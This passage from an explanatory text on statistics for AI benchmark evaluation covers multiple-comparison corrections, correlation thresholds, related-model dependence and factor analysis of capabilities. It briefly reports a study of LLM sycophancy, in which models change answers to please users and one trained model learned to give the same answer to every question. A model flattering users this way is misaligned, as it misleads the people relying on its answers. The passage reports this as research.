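3. Stop at the first failure. Every p-value before it passes.

The relaxed thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive at or below α because the p-values are tested from smallest to largest. Suppose m₀ of the m effects don't exist. When the first of these passes, at most m − m₀ real effects can have passed before it, so its threshold is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls below α/m₀ is at most α.

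Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate instead, holding it at a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k the threshold kq/m.
3. Find the largest k at which the p-value is at or below its threshold. That p-value passes, and so does every smaller one.

Across m tests, a p-value cutoff of t produces at most mt false positives on average. If k results pass at t = kq/m, the fraction of them that are false should be about mt/k, which equals q.

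Suppose a team compares a new benchmark with ten older ones and gets these p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
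| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, seven results are significant at 0.05. The same two pass Bonferroni and Holm, and five pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Small changes in the p-values would make the procedures differ more. If the second-smallest p-value were 0.0053, it would pass Holm but fail Bonferroni. If the seventh were 0.035, it would meet its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, and the sixth would also pass, even though its p-value of 0.034 is above the threshold for its own rank.

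If the team had also run ten other tests, all with p-values above 0.05, and left them out of the paper, the correct m would be 20. One result would then pass Bonferroni or Holm, and only two would pass Benjamini–Hochberg. The other three of the five apparent discoveries would be due to undercounting the tests.

Benjamini–Hochberg has the opposite weakness, because adding easy tests makes it more lenient. Under Bonferroni or Holm, adding tests can never help a result pass. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the team could add ten tests whose answers nobody doubts, such as whether strong models beat weak ones at arithmetic. If each gives a p-value of 0.0001, the result of 0.041 moves from rank 7 of 10 to rank 17 of 20, and its threshold rises from 0.035 to 0.0425. It then passes, as do the six original results with smaller p-values. The false discovery rate across all twenty tests is still at most 5%,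 but that limit isn't guaranteed for the original ten alone.

Tests in AI evaluation are rarely independent, because they tend to use the same models and questions. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any kind of dependence, but they can become needlessly strict. If ten tests were copies of one another, Bonferroni's actual family-wise error rate would be 0.005 instead of 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a specific sense (roughly, a low p-value in one test never makes low p-values in the others less likely). Benjamini and Yekutieli's version covers all other cases by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and only the smallest p-value in the example would pass, fewer than under Bonferroni. Dependence also makes false positives occur together, so a false discovery rate that averages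 5% can mean no false positives in most studies and many in a few.

Holm is the better choice when a claim rests on one or two results, such as the announcement that a newly named disposition exists. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many results that someone will follow up, where a few false leads do little harm and missed effects do more. Any result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that readers can apply it to a single published result without knowing the other p-values.

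### How researchers correct in practice

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) give a complete count of their tests in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They trained small models to stop changing their answers to suit the user, comparing rewards, base models and rival methods in 26 training runs, and reported 166 tests. They treated all of these as one family, since the false discovery rate describes the whole set of comparisons in a paper, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05. Seventy-seven tests passed, all with p-values of at most 0.0228. Bonferroni would have required p-values of at most 0.0003.

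On average, about four of the 77 could be false, and nobody can tell which. The guarantee also applies only to the set as a whole, and readers may care about just part of it. To judge whether the training works on models in general, they would look at the runs on five different base models, where 16 of 35 results on long conversations passed. On the simpler true-or-false questions, three of the five models showed no significant fall in sycophancy. Every test was one-sided, for improvement only, so no deterioration could count as significant. The researchers trained each configuration once, so the p-values on the true-or-false questions concern how the trained model would do on other questions, not whether a second training run would turn out the same way.

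Abeliuk and his co-authors made a narrower correction. They asked three models for advice in nine areas of life, signing each request with a Chilean name that suggested high or low social status. They controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of individual words, but not across areas, models and metrics. With about ten other scores per reply, the comparison by status alone involves about 270 tests, of which 13 or 14 would fall below 0.05 by chance. The clearest pattern was in advice about employment, where GPT-4o mini's replies were warmer towards high-status names. Another model's replies were warmer towards low-status names, and the third model's showed no significant difference in tone. Abeliuk and colleagues therefore present the pattern across areas as descriptive, and the evidence supports little more than that.

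Arawjo ran simulations to find out how much the choice of correction matters, and built the results into a statistics package called evalstats. The simulations compared between three and 20 models or prompts on the same questions. Power here means the share of runs in which the truly best option came out significantly different from all the others. These are the averages for scores on a continuous scale:

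| Procedure | Runs with any false positive | Power to identify the best |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm by ruling out impossible combinations of results. If A differs from B, then C cannot equal both. So after one of three comparisons has passed, at most one of the other two can be a case of no difference, and the next threshold can be α instead of α/2. Romano–Wolf uses the data to measure dependence between the comparisons. It resamples the questions, keeping all the scores on a question together, and records how large the biggest difference tends to be by chance alone. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more questions, and Shaffer for fewer questions or for pass-or-fail scores when some option has fewer than five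 passes or fewer than five failures.

The low error rate for Benjamini–Hochberg could be misleading because it comes from runs with no real differences. Every discovery in those runs was false, so the false discovery rate equalled the family-wise error rate. When some differences are real, the procedure allows more false positives.

The procedures that control family-wise error differ in power by only about two percentage points. The amount of data matters far more. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a developer compared eight prompts in pairs, making 28 comparisons. With evalstats, the developer could rule out the worst prompt in 3% of samples when there were 20 test questions and in 97% when there were 80.

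### How large a correlation must be

More questions can settle whether one model beats another. They help much less with whether two properties go together across models, because each model supplies only one point to that correlation. Ronald Fisher's approximation shows how much a small number of models limits the answer. It converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). If the true correlation is zero and the n models are independent, z is roughly normal around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). A normal variable lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean 5% of the time, so r is significant at 0.05 when

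|r| > tanh(1.96/√(n − 3)),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, reverses Fisher's conversion. For 24 models, 1.96/√21 is 0.43 and the threshold is 0.40.

If the true correlation is just above the significance threshold, the measured correlation will fall below the threshold in about half of samples. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true correlation must be about tanh(2.80/√(n − 3)).

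| Models | Significant at 0.05 | Detected 80% of the time | Significant after Bonferroni for 666 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 13 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 134 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

These figures are for ordinary correlations. In small samples, rank correlations must be slightly larger to reach significance, which is why the threshold was 0.79 for the seven-model trade-off that disappeared when Wang and colleagues added more models.

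The last column of the table uses the numbers from a real study. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, which gives 666 pairs (37 × 36/2). If no behaviours were related, about 33 pairs would still pass the 0.40 threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction lowers the required p-value to 0.05/666, or 0.000075, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.96 and raises the threshold to 0.70. The average correlation among the 37 behaviours was 0.54, so a typical pair would be significant if it were the only one tested, but not after correction for 666 tests.

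The pattern may still be real, since about 95% of the correlations were positive and unrelated behaviours would give about half. A researcher who wants to know whether the behaviours are related in general can run one test instead of 666, by shuffling each column of scores among the models thousands of times and counting how often the average correlation is at least as high as the real one. OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) used this method on 33 evaluations. However, both shuffling and Fisher's formula treat the models as interchangeable and unrelated.

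### Why related models count for less

Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name. The new model keeps most of what the original learned. If a base model happens to be good at mathematics and prone to flattery, ten variants of it will probably be both. A score matrix that contains all ten will then seem to show that the two traits are related, even though they coincided only once, in the base model.

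*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. These models descended from six different base models. A correlation across 21 independent models is significant at 0.43, but across six it must reach 0.81. Model names do not reliably show which models are related. The same study compared model weights and found that miqu-1-70b, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was almost certainly related to Meta's Llama 2.

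Shared descent affects some scores more than others. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted the scores of models derived from a common base. Predictions from a method that combined family trees with other models' results correlated at 0.72 with the true scores, compared with 0.46 for a method borrowed from recommender systems. But averaging the scores of a model's relatives was a poor predictor of how well it follows instructions (0.18), perhaps because further training changes that ability most.

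Related models distort a correlation between two benchmarks only if they score alike on both. Suppose n models come in families of g, and scores within a family have a correlation of ρ₁ on one benchmark and ρ₂ on the other. If the benchmarks have no true correlation, the measured correlation varies by chance about as much as it would among n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ₁ρ₂) independent models. For example, 24 models, four from each of six developers, count as about 10 independent models if ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 0.7, and the correlation needed for significance rises from 0.40 to 0.64. The 24 would count as six if models from the same developer scored identically on both benchmarks, and as 24 if they were no more alike than unrelated models on at least one.

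Researchers rarely know ρ₁ and ρ₂, but they can estimate the effect by resampling. An ordinary bootstrap draws models at random from the matrix, with replacement, until it has as many as the matrix contains. It then recalculates the correlation, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A cluster bootstrap draws developers instead, and includes all of a developer's models each time it draws that developer. Coincidences shared by one developer's models then enter or drop out of the sample together, which widens the interval.

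The same principle applies whenever observations come in groups. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had 670 model answers to 52 prompts and calculated an interval as if there were only 52 observations. This makes the interval about 3.6 times as wide as it would be if all 670 answers counted as separate observations. In *Post-Training Recipe*, resampling whole groups of conversations widened the intervals by about half.

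Wang and her co-authors compared two tests of whether models go along with harmful requests. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the correlation between the tests was 0.72 across 19 models. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.4 to 0.9. When they resampled by developer, the interval was 0.17 to 0.97, which excludes zero but allows anything from a weak relation to an almost perfect one.

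Such intervals are rough when there are few developers to draw from, and Wang and her co-authors had at most nine. Arawjo's simulations found that most kinds of bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow with fewer than 100 questions, and the problem is probably worse with nine developers. A simple additional check is to recompute the estimate with each developer left out in turn. When Wang and her co-authors did this for the correlation that had vanished, the estimate ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, so they don't claim that the true value is zero either. The same check can be done with single models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a correlation with model size that was significant under the bootstrap but fell to 0.12 in one setting when one influential model was left out.

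Grouping models by developer won't remove all dependence between them. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) gives slight support for grouping this way. It ranked adjectives by how strongly they affected each model, and the only notable correlation was between two OpenAI models (0.44). But companies also train on much of the same public text, and some train their models on the outputs of a competitor's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models that produce text in similar ways tend to fail together, and that this remained true to some degree after allowing for inferred ancestry. An interval from resampling by developer may therefore still be too narrow.

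When a study compares pairs of models, the pairs are not independent. Twenty-four models make 276 pairs, for example, but each model appears in 23 of them. *Spanner* (2026), which uses models' weights to measure how closely they are related, accounts for this with a Mantel test. The test shuffles the models' identities, so that all of a model's pairs move together, and compares the real correlation with those from 9,999 shuffles. *Spanner* also resamples by lineage, because its models come from 54 documented families.

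### What correction leaves untouched

All these methods guard against mistaking chance for a relation or a difference. When researchers claim that a property is new, the usual risk is that they have overlooked an existing relation, and strict correction increases that risk. Among the 666 pairs, two behaviours with a correlation of 0.6 would miss Bonferroni's threshold of 0.70, and a researcher could report that they were not significantly related. Yet the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 across 24 models runs from 0.26 to 0.81, so one behaviour might largely duplicate the other. To show that two properties are distinct, researchers need an interval that rules out a close relation, not just a non-significant result.

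Correction also doesn't reveal whether a score measures the wrong thing. Mytsyk and colleagues defined sycophancy as the share of questions on which a model changed its answer after the user gave an opinion. Under one reward, the model learned to give the same answer to every question. Because its answer never changed, its sycophancy score fell by 24 percentage points, which was significant even among 166 tests. Its accuracy when users gave their opinions fell by 25 points. The researchers marked the result as a collapse, which they could detect only from the accuracy figures.

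A significant result can also come from testing the wrong hypothesis. Rahul and his co-authors imagine a model that rates women three points higher on anxiety than men, and Muslims four points higher on depression than Hindus. By Pythagoras's theorem, a Muslim woman is then five points from a Hindu man, further than a Hindu woman (three) or a Muslim man (four). Many audits would report this as a special bias against the combination, but the model has only added two separate biases. In 150 artificial datasets where no combination had an effect beyond the sum of its parts, the usual method flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups, while a method that compared each subgroup with that sum flagged 0.09. The usual method tests whether identity has any effect. It did in these datasets, so the small p-values were correct, but they were not evidence of a special bias against combinations, and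 with enough data they would fall below any threshold.

Biased judges also cause false positives, even when they agree well with human graders. In Arawjo's simulations of scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when a biased judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often describe as almost perfect. A likely reason is that a consistent judge's scores contain less random error to hide its bias, so the bias is easier to detect and mistake for a finding. Researchers can correct the result by having people grade a random sample of replies under each condition and adjusting for the average gap between their grades and the judge's.

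Arawjo illustrates this with artificial data in which a new prompt improved a system's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge gave longer replies higher scores. The difference in the judge's scores was −0.08. Correcting the estimate with 15 human grades for each prompt gave 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Grading more replies with the judge alone would have narrowed the interval without removing the bias.

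## Estimating how many capabilities a set of benchmarks measures

After ruling out chance as the source of the correlations in a score matrix, an assessor can ask how many capabilities the benchmarks measure. Twelve benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79, like Zhu's, can't measure twelve unrelated capabilities, but the average doesn't show whether they measure one, two or five. Psychologists have worked on this problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. AI researchers now apply the psychologists' methods to benchmarks and have found between one and eight capabilities.

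### Principal components

Suppose that many models have taken four benchmarks, two in mathematics and two in coding, with these invented correlations:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Python | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Python | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Debugging | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Researchers first standardise the scores to give every benchmark a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most across models when the squared weights add up to 1. In this matrix, it gives every benchmark a weight of 0.5 and has a variance of 3.0. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, gives the mathematics benchmarks weights of +0.5 and the coding benchmarks weights of −0.5. It therefore separates models that are better at mathematics from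 those better at coding, and its variance is 0.6. Of the last two components, one contrasts algebra with geometry and the other contrasts Python with debugging. Each has a variance of 0.2.

In matrix terms, Rw = vw, where R is the correlation matrix, w is a component's list of weights (an eigenvector) and v is the component's variance (an eigenvalue). The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so the first component accounts for 3.0/4, or 75%, of the variance. A benchmark's loading on a component is its weight times the square root of the eigenvalue, which equals the correlation between the benchmark and the component. All four benchmarks have loadings of 0.87 on the first component.

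### Shared and benchmark-specific variance

Principal components summarise everything in the scores, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. Latent factor analysis sets that part aside. Its common-factor equation describes the score of model i on benchmark j as

x_ij = λ_j1 f_i1 + λ_j2 f_i2 + … + λ_jm f_im + u_ij,

where each f is the model's level on one of m latent factors, each λ is a loading, and u is the part specific to that benchmark. The specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, so only the latent factors can make two benchmarks correlate. If the latent factors are themselves uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the correlation between benchmarks j and k is λ_j1 λ_k1 + … + λ_jm λ_km. The sum of a benchmark's squared loadings is its communality, the share of its variance that the latent factors explain, and the rest is its uniqueness.

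Two latent factors reproduce the invented matrix exactly, with a communality of 0.8 and a uniqueness of 0.2 for every benchmark. The larger factor accounts for 70% of the total variance, slightly less than the 75% for the first principal component, which also includes some benchmark-specific variance. The two methods differ more when a fifth benchmark, uncorrelated with the other four, is added. It has its own principal component but no latent factor, because latent factors capture only the variance that benchmarks share.

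If only one benchmark measures a capability, latent factor analysis counts the variance from that capability as part of the benchmark's uniqueness, together with random error. Anyone who claims to have found a new capability therefore needs at least one more benchmark that measures it before it can appear as a latent factor.

The equation also leaves the loadings open to rotation, because many sets of loadings produce the same correlations:

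| Benchmarks | Before rotation: latent factor 1 | Before rotation: latent factor 2 | After rotation: latent factor 1 | After rotation: latent factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, geometry | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Python, debugging | 0.84 | −0.32 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

Before rotation, the latent factors look like general capability and relative strength in mathematics over coding. After rotation, they look like mathematical skill and coding skill, and each accounts for 40% of the variance. Varimax, a popular method, rotates the latent factors until each has a few large loadings and many small ones, but keeps them uncorrelated. Oblimin lets them correlate, so in this example each could have loadings of 0.89 on its own two benchmarks and zero on the others, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two factors. All of these descriptions fit the data perfectly, so the data cannot be used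 to choose between them. One researcher may therefore report separate skills and another a general capability from the same data.

### How many latent factors to keep

Real correlations are less tidy than these, and some of the smaller latent factors will be noise. Kaiser's rule, the oldest for dropping them, keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a component should account for more variance than a single benchmark does. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher keeps the components before the point where they level off. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, generates random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, or shuffles each benchmark's scores across models, and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than those of their random counterparts.

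Kaiser's rule keeps too many components when there are few models. If the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks were random numbers, about 18 components would have eigenvalues above 1, and the largest eigenvalue would be above 3. Parallel analysis avoids this mistake because its threshold depends on the size of the matrix.

However, both rules can keep too few components when one is very large. In the invented matrix, the first eigenvalue is 3.0 and the other three sum to 1.0, so none of them can exceed 1. In random data, the second of four eigenvalues is typically about 1 or a little more. Both rules would therefore keep only one component, no matter how many models took the tests, even though mathematics and coding are distinct by construction in this example.

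Researchers can also fit a model with a given number of latent factors and check how well it reproduces the correlations between benchmark scores. The usual fit indices are the CFI, TLI, SRMR and RMSEA. The CFI and TLI compare the model with one in which no benchmarks are related, and should be at least 0.95. The SRMR and RMSEA measure misfit, and should be at most 0.08. The SRMR is roughly the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations, while the RMSEA is based on a statistical test of the model and allows for the model's complexity.

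The SRMR and RMSEA can give conflicting results about how well a model fits. A model with one latent factor fits the invented matrix best when it predicts a correlation of 0.67 between every pair of benchmarks, which is too low within each subject and too high across subjects. The SRMR is 0.07, which is acceptable, but the RMSEA is 0.47, which is very poor. Small errors raise the RMSEA sharply when benchmarks have little specific variance, as is often the case for AI benchmarks.

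In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which benchmarks can load on which latent factors, then tests whether that structure fits the data. The predicted correlation matrix is ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, where Λ contains the loadings, Φ the correlations between latent factors and Ψ the specific variances. In a bifactor model, every benchmark loads on a general latent factor, groups of benchmarks also share narrower factors, and none of the factors are correlated with each other. Such a model would again fit the invented matrix perfectly if each benchmark had a loading of 0.77 on the general factor and 0.45 on a factor for either mathematics or coding. It uses three latent factors where two were enough before, so the number of factors depends partly on how the researcher chooses to describe the data.

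### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks. Using the Hull method, which balances fit against complexity, they chose three correlated latent factors and named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The factors explained 82% of the variance, but the fit was poor (CFI = 0.70, RMSEA = 0.26). A Bayesian analysis, which is more reliable with small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks. However, it used the same 29 models, so it did not test whether the groups would appear in others.

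The reasoning latent factor is especially fragile because two models account for 78% of the variance in its published scores. These models, both versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, scored 3.6 and 3.1, and no other model scored above 1.1. The factor may reflect little more than the difference between one advanced model line and the other models available at the time.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed far more models. They started with 3,862 from the Hugging Face website, where anyone can publish a model, and removed near-duplicates by comparing scores and names, which left 591. Scores on every pair of their 12 tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. They expected to find four broad abilities beneath a general one, as in a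 leading theory of human intelligence, but a statistical model with that structure gave impossible results, including negative variances. Parallel analysis then suggested one latent factor, but a one-factor model fit the data poorly (a TLI of 0.81).

They eventually accepted a bifactor model, with a general latent factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. The model also allowed extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests. Its SRMR was excellent (0.025), but its RMSEA of 0.089 was above their own cutoff. The high RMSEA probably matters little, since the SRMR was so low. The bigger weakness is that they revised the model after seeing the data and tested it on the same data. The strong general latent factor doesn't depend on those revisions, but the narrower one might.

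More recent studies still disagree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed scores for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated a single latent factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. But a benchmark with a loading of 0.76 has 42% of its variance outside the latent factor, which could include a real skill that no other benchmark in the set measures.

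Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight latent factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and they used Varimax rotation. The eight include everyday language understanding, comprehension of long documents and graduate-level reasoning. Leaving out a random 30% of the models shifted the factors by less than 14 degrees, and leaving out single benchmarks changed them even less. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared.

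These checks make it unlikely that all eight skills are noise, but some are much better supported than others. Eight benchmarks have loadings of about 0.8 or more on the latent factor for long documents. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is only 0.38, so that factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any benchmark. Maimon and his co-authors also compared both skill scores and benchmark scores with people's preferences between chatbots, using the 13 models that had all the data. The average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the preferences, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the benchmark scores. The skills are therefore more useful for describing models than for predicting which ones people prefer.

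Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the largest sample, more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They fitted six possible structures to the models' right and wrong answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and judged each structure by its RMSEA and by how well it predicted answers held back from the fitting. In this table, AUC is the probability that a structure rates a correct answer as more likely to be correct than an incorrect one, and the last column is the average prediction error.

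| Structure | RMSEA | AUC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated latent factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general latent factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A general latent factor acting through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated latent factors | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor: one general, six specific, all uncorrelated | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
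| Bifactor with correlated specific latent factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The most flexible structure had the best RMSEA but predicted held-out answers poorly, which suggests that it fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor model, which did well on all three measures. Its advantage over the model with six unrelated latent factors comes almost entirely from RMSEA, since the two predict answers about equally well.

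They also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks and refitted the structures. The flexible ones still fitted well, so a question's benchmark doesn't fully indicate what the question measures. Some pairs of questions were also more closely related than any of the six structures could explain. The data therefore support a strong general latent factor much better than they support six specific factors matching the benchmarks' names.

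### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Basis for the number | Latent factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Revised bifactor model | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8, uncorrelated |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
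| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6, by question | Comparison of six structures | 1 general, 6 specific |

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide the number of factors and how they rotate them. For K benchmarks with an average correlation of r̄, the first principal component accounts for at least (1 + (K − 1)r̄)/K of the variance. The average correlation across the 27 tasks in Burnell's data was 0.56, so a single component would have explained at least 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues reported 33%, 31% and 17% for their three factors because rotation had spread the general dimension among them. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which has the same effect, so the eight skills they found are not evidence against a general dimension. Requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance also makes a high count more likely, because researchers must keep adding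 factors until they reach that threshold. Haznitrama and colleagues stopped at 75%.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models. Burnell's sample included both models trained only to predict text and models with further training to follow instructions. Instruction-trained models tended to do worse at predicting text (a correlation of −0.50) and better at reasoning (+0.44), which made language modelling and reasoning look more like separate capabilities. In a sample of only instruction-trained models, that contrast would largely disappear.

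A wide spread of model sizes or release dates has the opposite effect, because small or old models do badly on nearly everything and large or new ones do well. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured the effect of release date in 19 models scored on five benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% of the variance in scores (on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions). Even if those two benchmarks were unrelated among models released at the same time, the shared trend would give them a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. When Krakauer removed the trend from all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the general dimension remained. Kearns makes a similar adjustment for model size.

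Krakauer also suggests that the general dimension weakened after developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024. However, the later group contains only four models, and random scores for four models on four benchmarks would produce a first component that explains roughly 60%. The 64% is therefore almost no evidence about the structure of capabilities. Krakauer calls the pattern suggestive and says the sample is too small to confirm it.

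The choice of benchmarks limits what an analysis can find. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used came from one benchmark, MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. Their three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 and 0.99, so the analysis counted practically the same test three times, which inflates the general latent factor. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they say that their tests may be too similar. Burnell's language-modelling latent factor appeared because HELM contains several tests of text prediction. With only one such test, the analysis would have treated the variance behind this factor as specific to that benchmark.

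Studies of individual questions are also hard to compare with studies of total scores. Suppose that two questions from the same benchmark have a correlation of 0.12 and two from different benchmarks 0.10. For benchmarks of 100 questions each, the correlation between total scores would be 0.10/(0.12 + 0.88/100), or 0.78. The general dimension would seem weak in the answers and strong in the totals, although both describe the same models. Totals average out what is specific to each question, which makes broad patterns clearer but hides any clusters within a benchmark. This is why Hardy and his co-authors could find related questions that an analysis of total scores would have missed.

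The five studies' results may be more compatible than their different counts of capabilities suggest. All five are consistent with a large general dimension, and none establishes how many smaller ones there are.

### Does one latent factor mean one ability?

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that many independent causes can produce the same correlations between tests as a single general ability would, if each test draws on a large number of those causes and the tests overlap in which ones they draw on. Correlated benchmark scores therefore don't establish that models have a single underlying ability, such as general intelligence, that causes them to do well on every benchmark.

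Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, all equally important, and each benchmark draws on a random selection of them. If benchmark j uses a fraction p_j of the skills and benchmark k uses p_k, they share about 1,000 × p_j × p_k skills. The correlation between their scores is the number of shared skills divided by the geometric mean of the numbers they use:

r = 1,000 p_j p_k / √(1,000 p_j × 1,000 p_k) = √p_j × √p_k.

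The common-factor equation gives exactly this result for one latent factor with loadings of √p_j and √p_k. If ten benchmarks each used three quarters of the skills, every correlation would be about 0.75, and one latent factor would account for 75% of the variance, the same share that Haznitrama and colleagues report. But only about 56 of the 1,000 skills would contribute to all ten benchmarks. The latent factor would summarize the scores well, but it would not correspond to any single ability.

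Krakauer therefore distinguishes a general dimension in the statistics from a general ability that causes the scores, and notes that in Thomson's theory the dimension exists without the ability. The same is true of other theories, including one in which separate abilities become correlated because they help one another develop.

For AI, another possible explanation is that developers work on everything at once. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contrasts a "deep" world, where one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, where developers have to improve each ability separately but improve them all because customers want them. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

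The same analysis provides a little evidence for the contingent world. In Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, the first principal component explained about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant under parallel analysis. Models scored high on it if they were good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time were not equally strong at mathematics. But a component that mainly separates two companies may rest on very few independent observations, and Epoch AI calls the evidence weak.

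Evidence that some kinds of training affect only certain benchmarks is more informative, because a single ability should make all the scores move together. In the leaderboard data of Hardy and colleagues, larger models had much higher levels of the general latent factor. The factor specific to an instruction-following test had no clear relation to size, but was far higher in models set up for chat. These models also tended to be lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. So at least some capabilities respond to training separately. The strong effect of size doesn't show whether the general factor is a single ability, since a larger model might have more of one ability or might have learned more of Thomson's thousand skills. Training copies of one model on coding alone could help separate these explanations. If their scores also rose on unrelated benchmarks,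 overlapping skills would become a less convincing explanation.

The correlations that remain after removing the first component can also mislead. Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks then became negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as trade-offs that the general dimension had hidden. But all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remainders must then sum to about zero, which makes the average correlation among five benchmarks close to −1/4 whether or not trade-offs exist. The two pairs that stayed strongly positive are better evidence of narrower abilities, because they did so even though this effect lowers correlations. They were two difficult reasoning benchmarks (0.59) and the grade-school mathematics and coding benchmarks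 (0.53).

### What a single scale is good for

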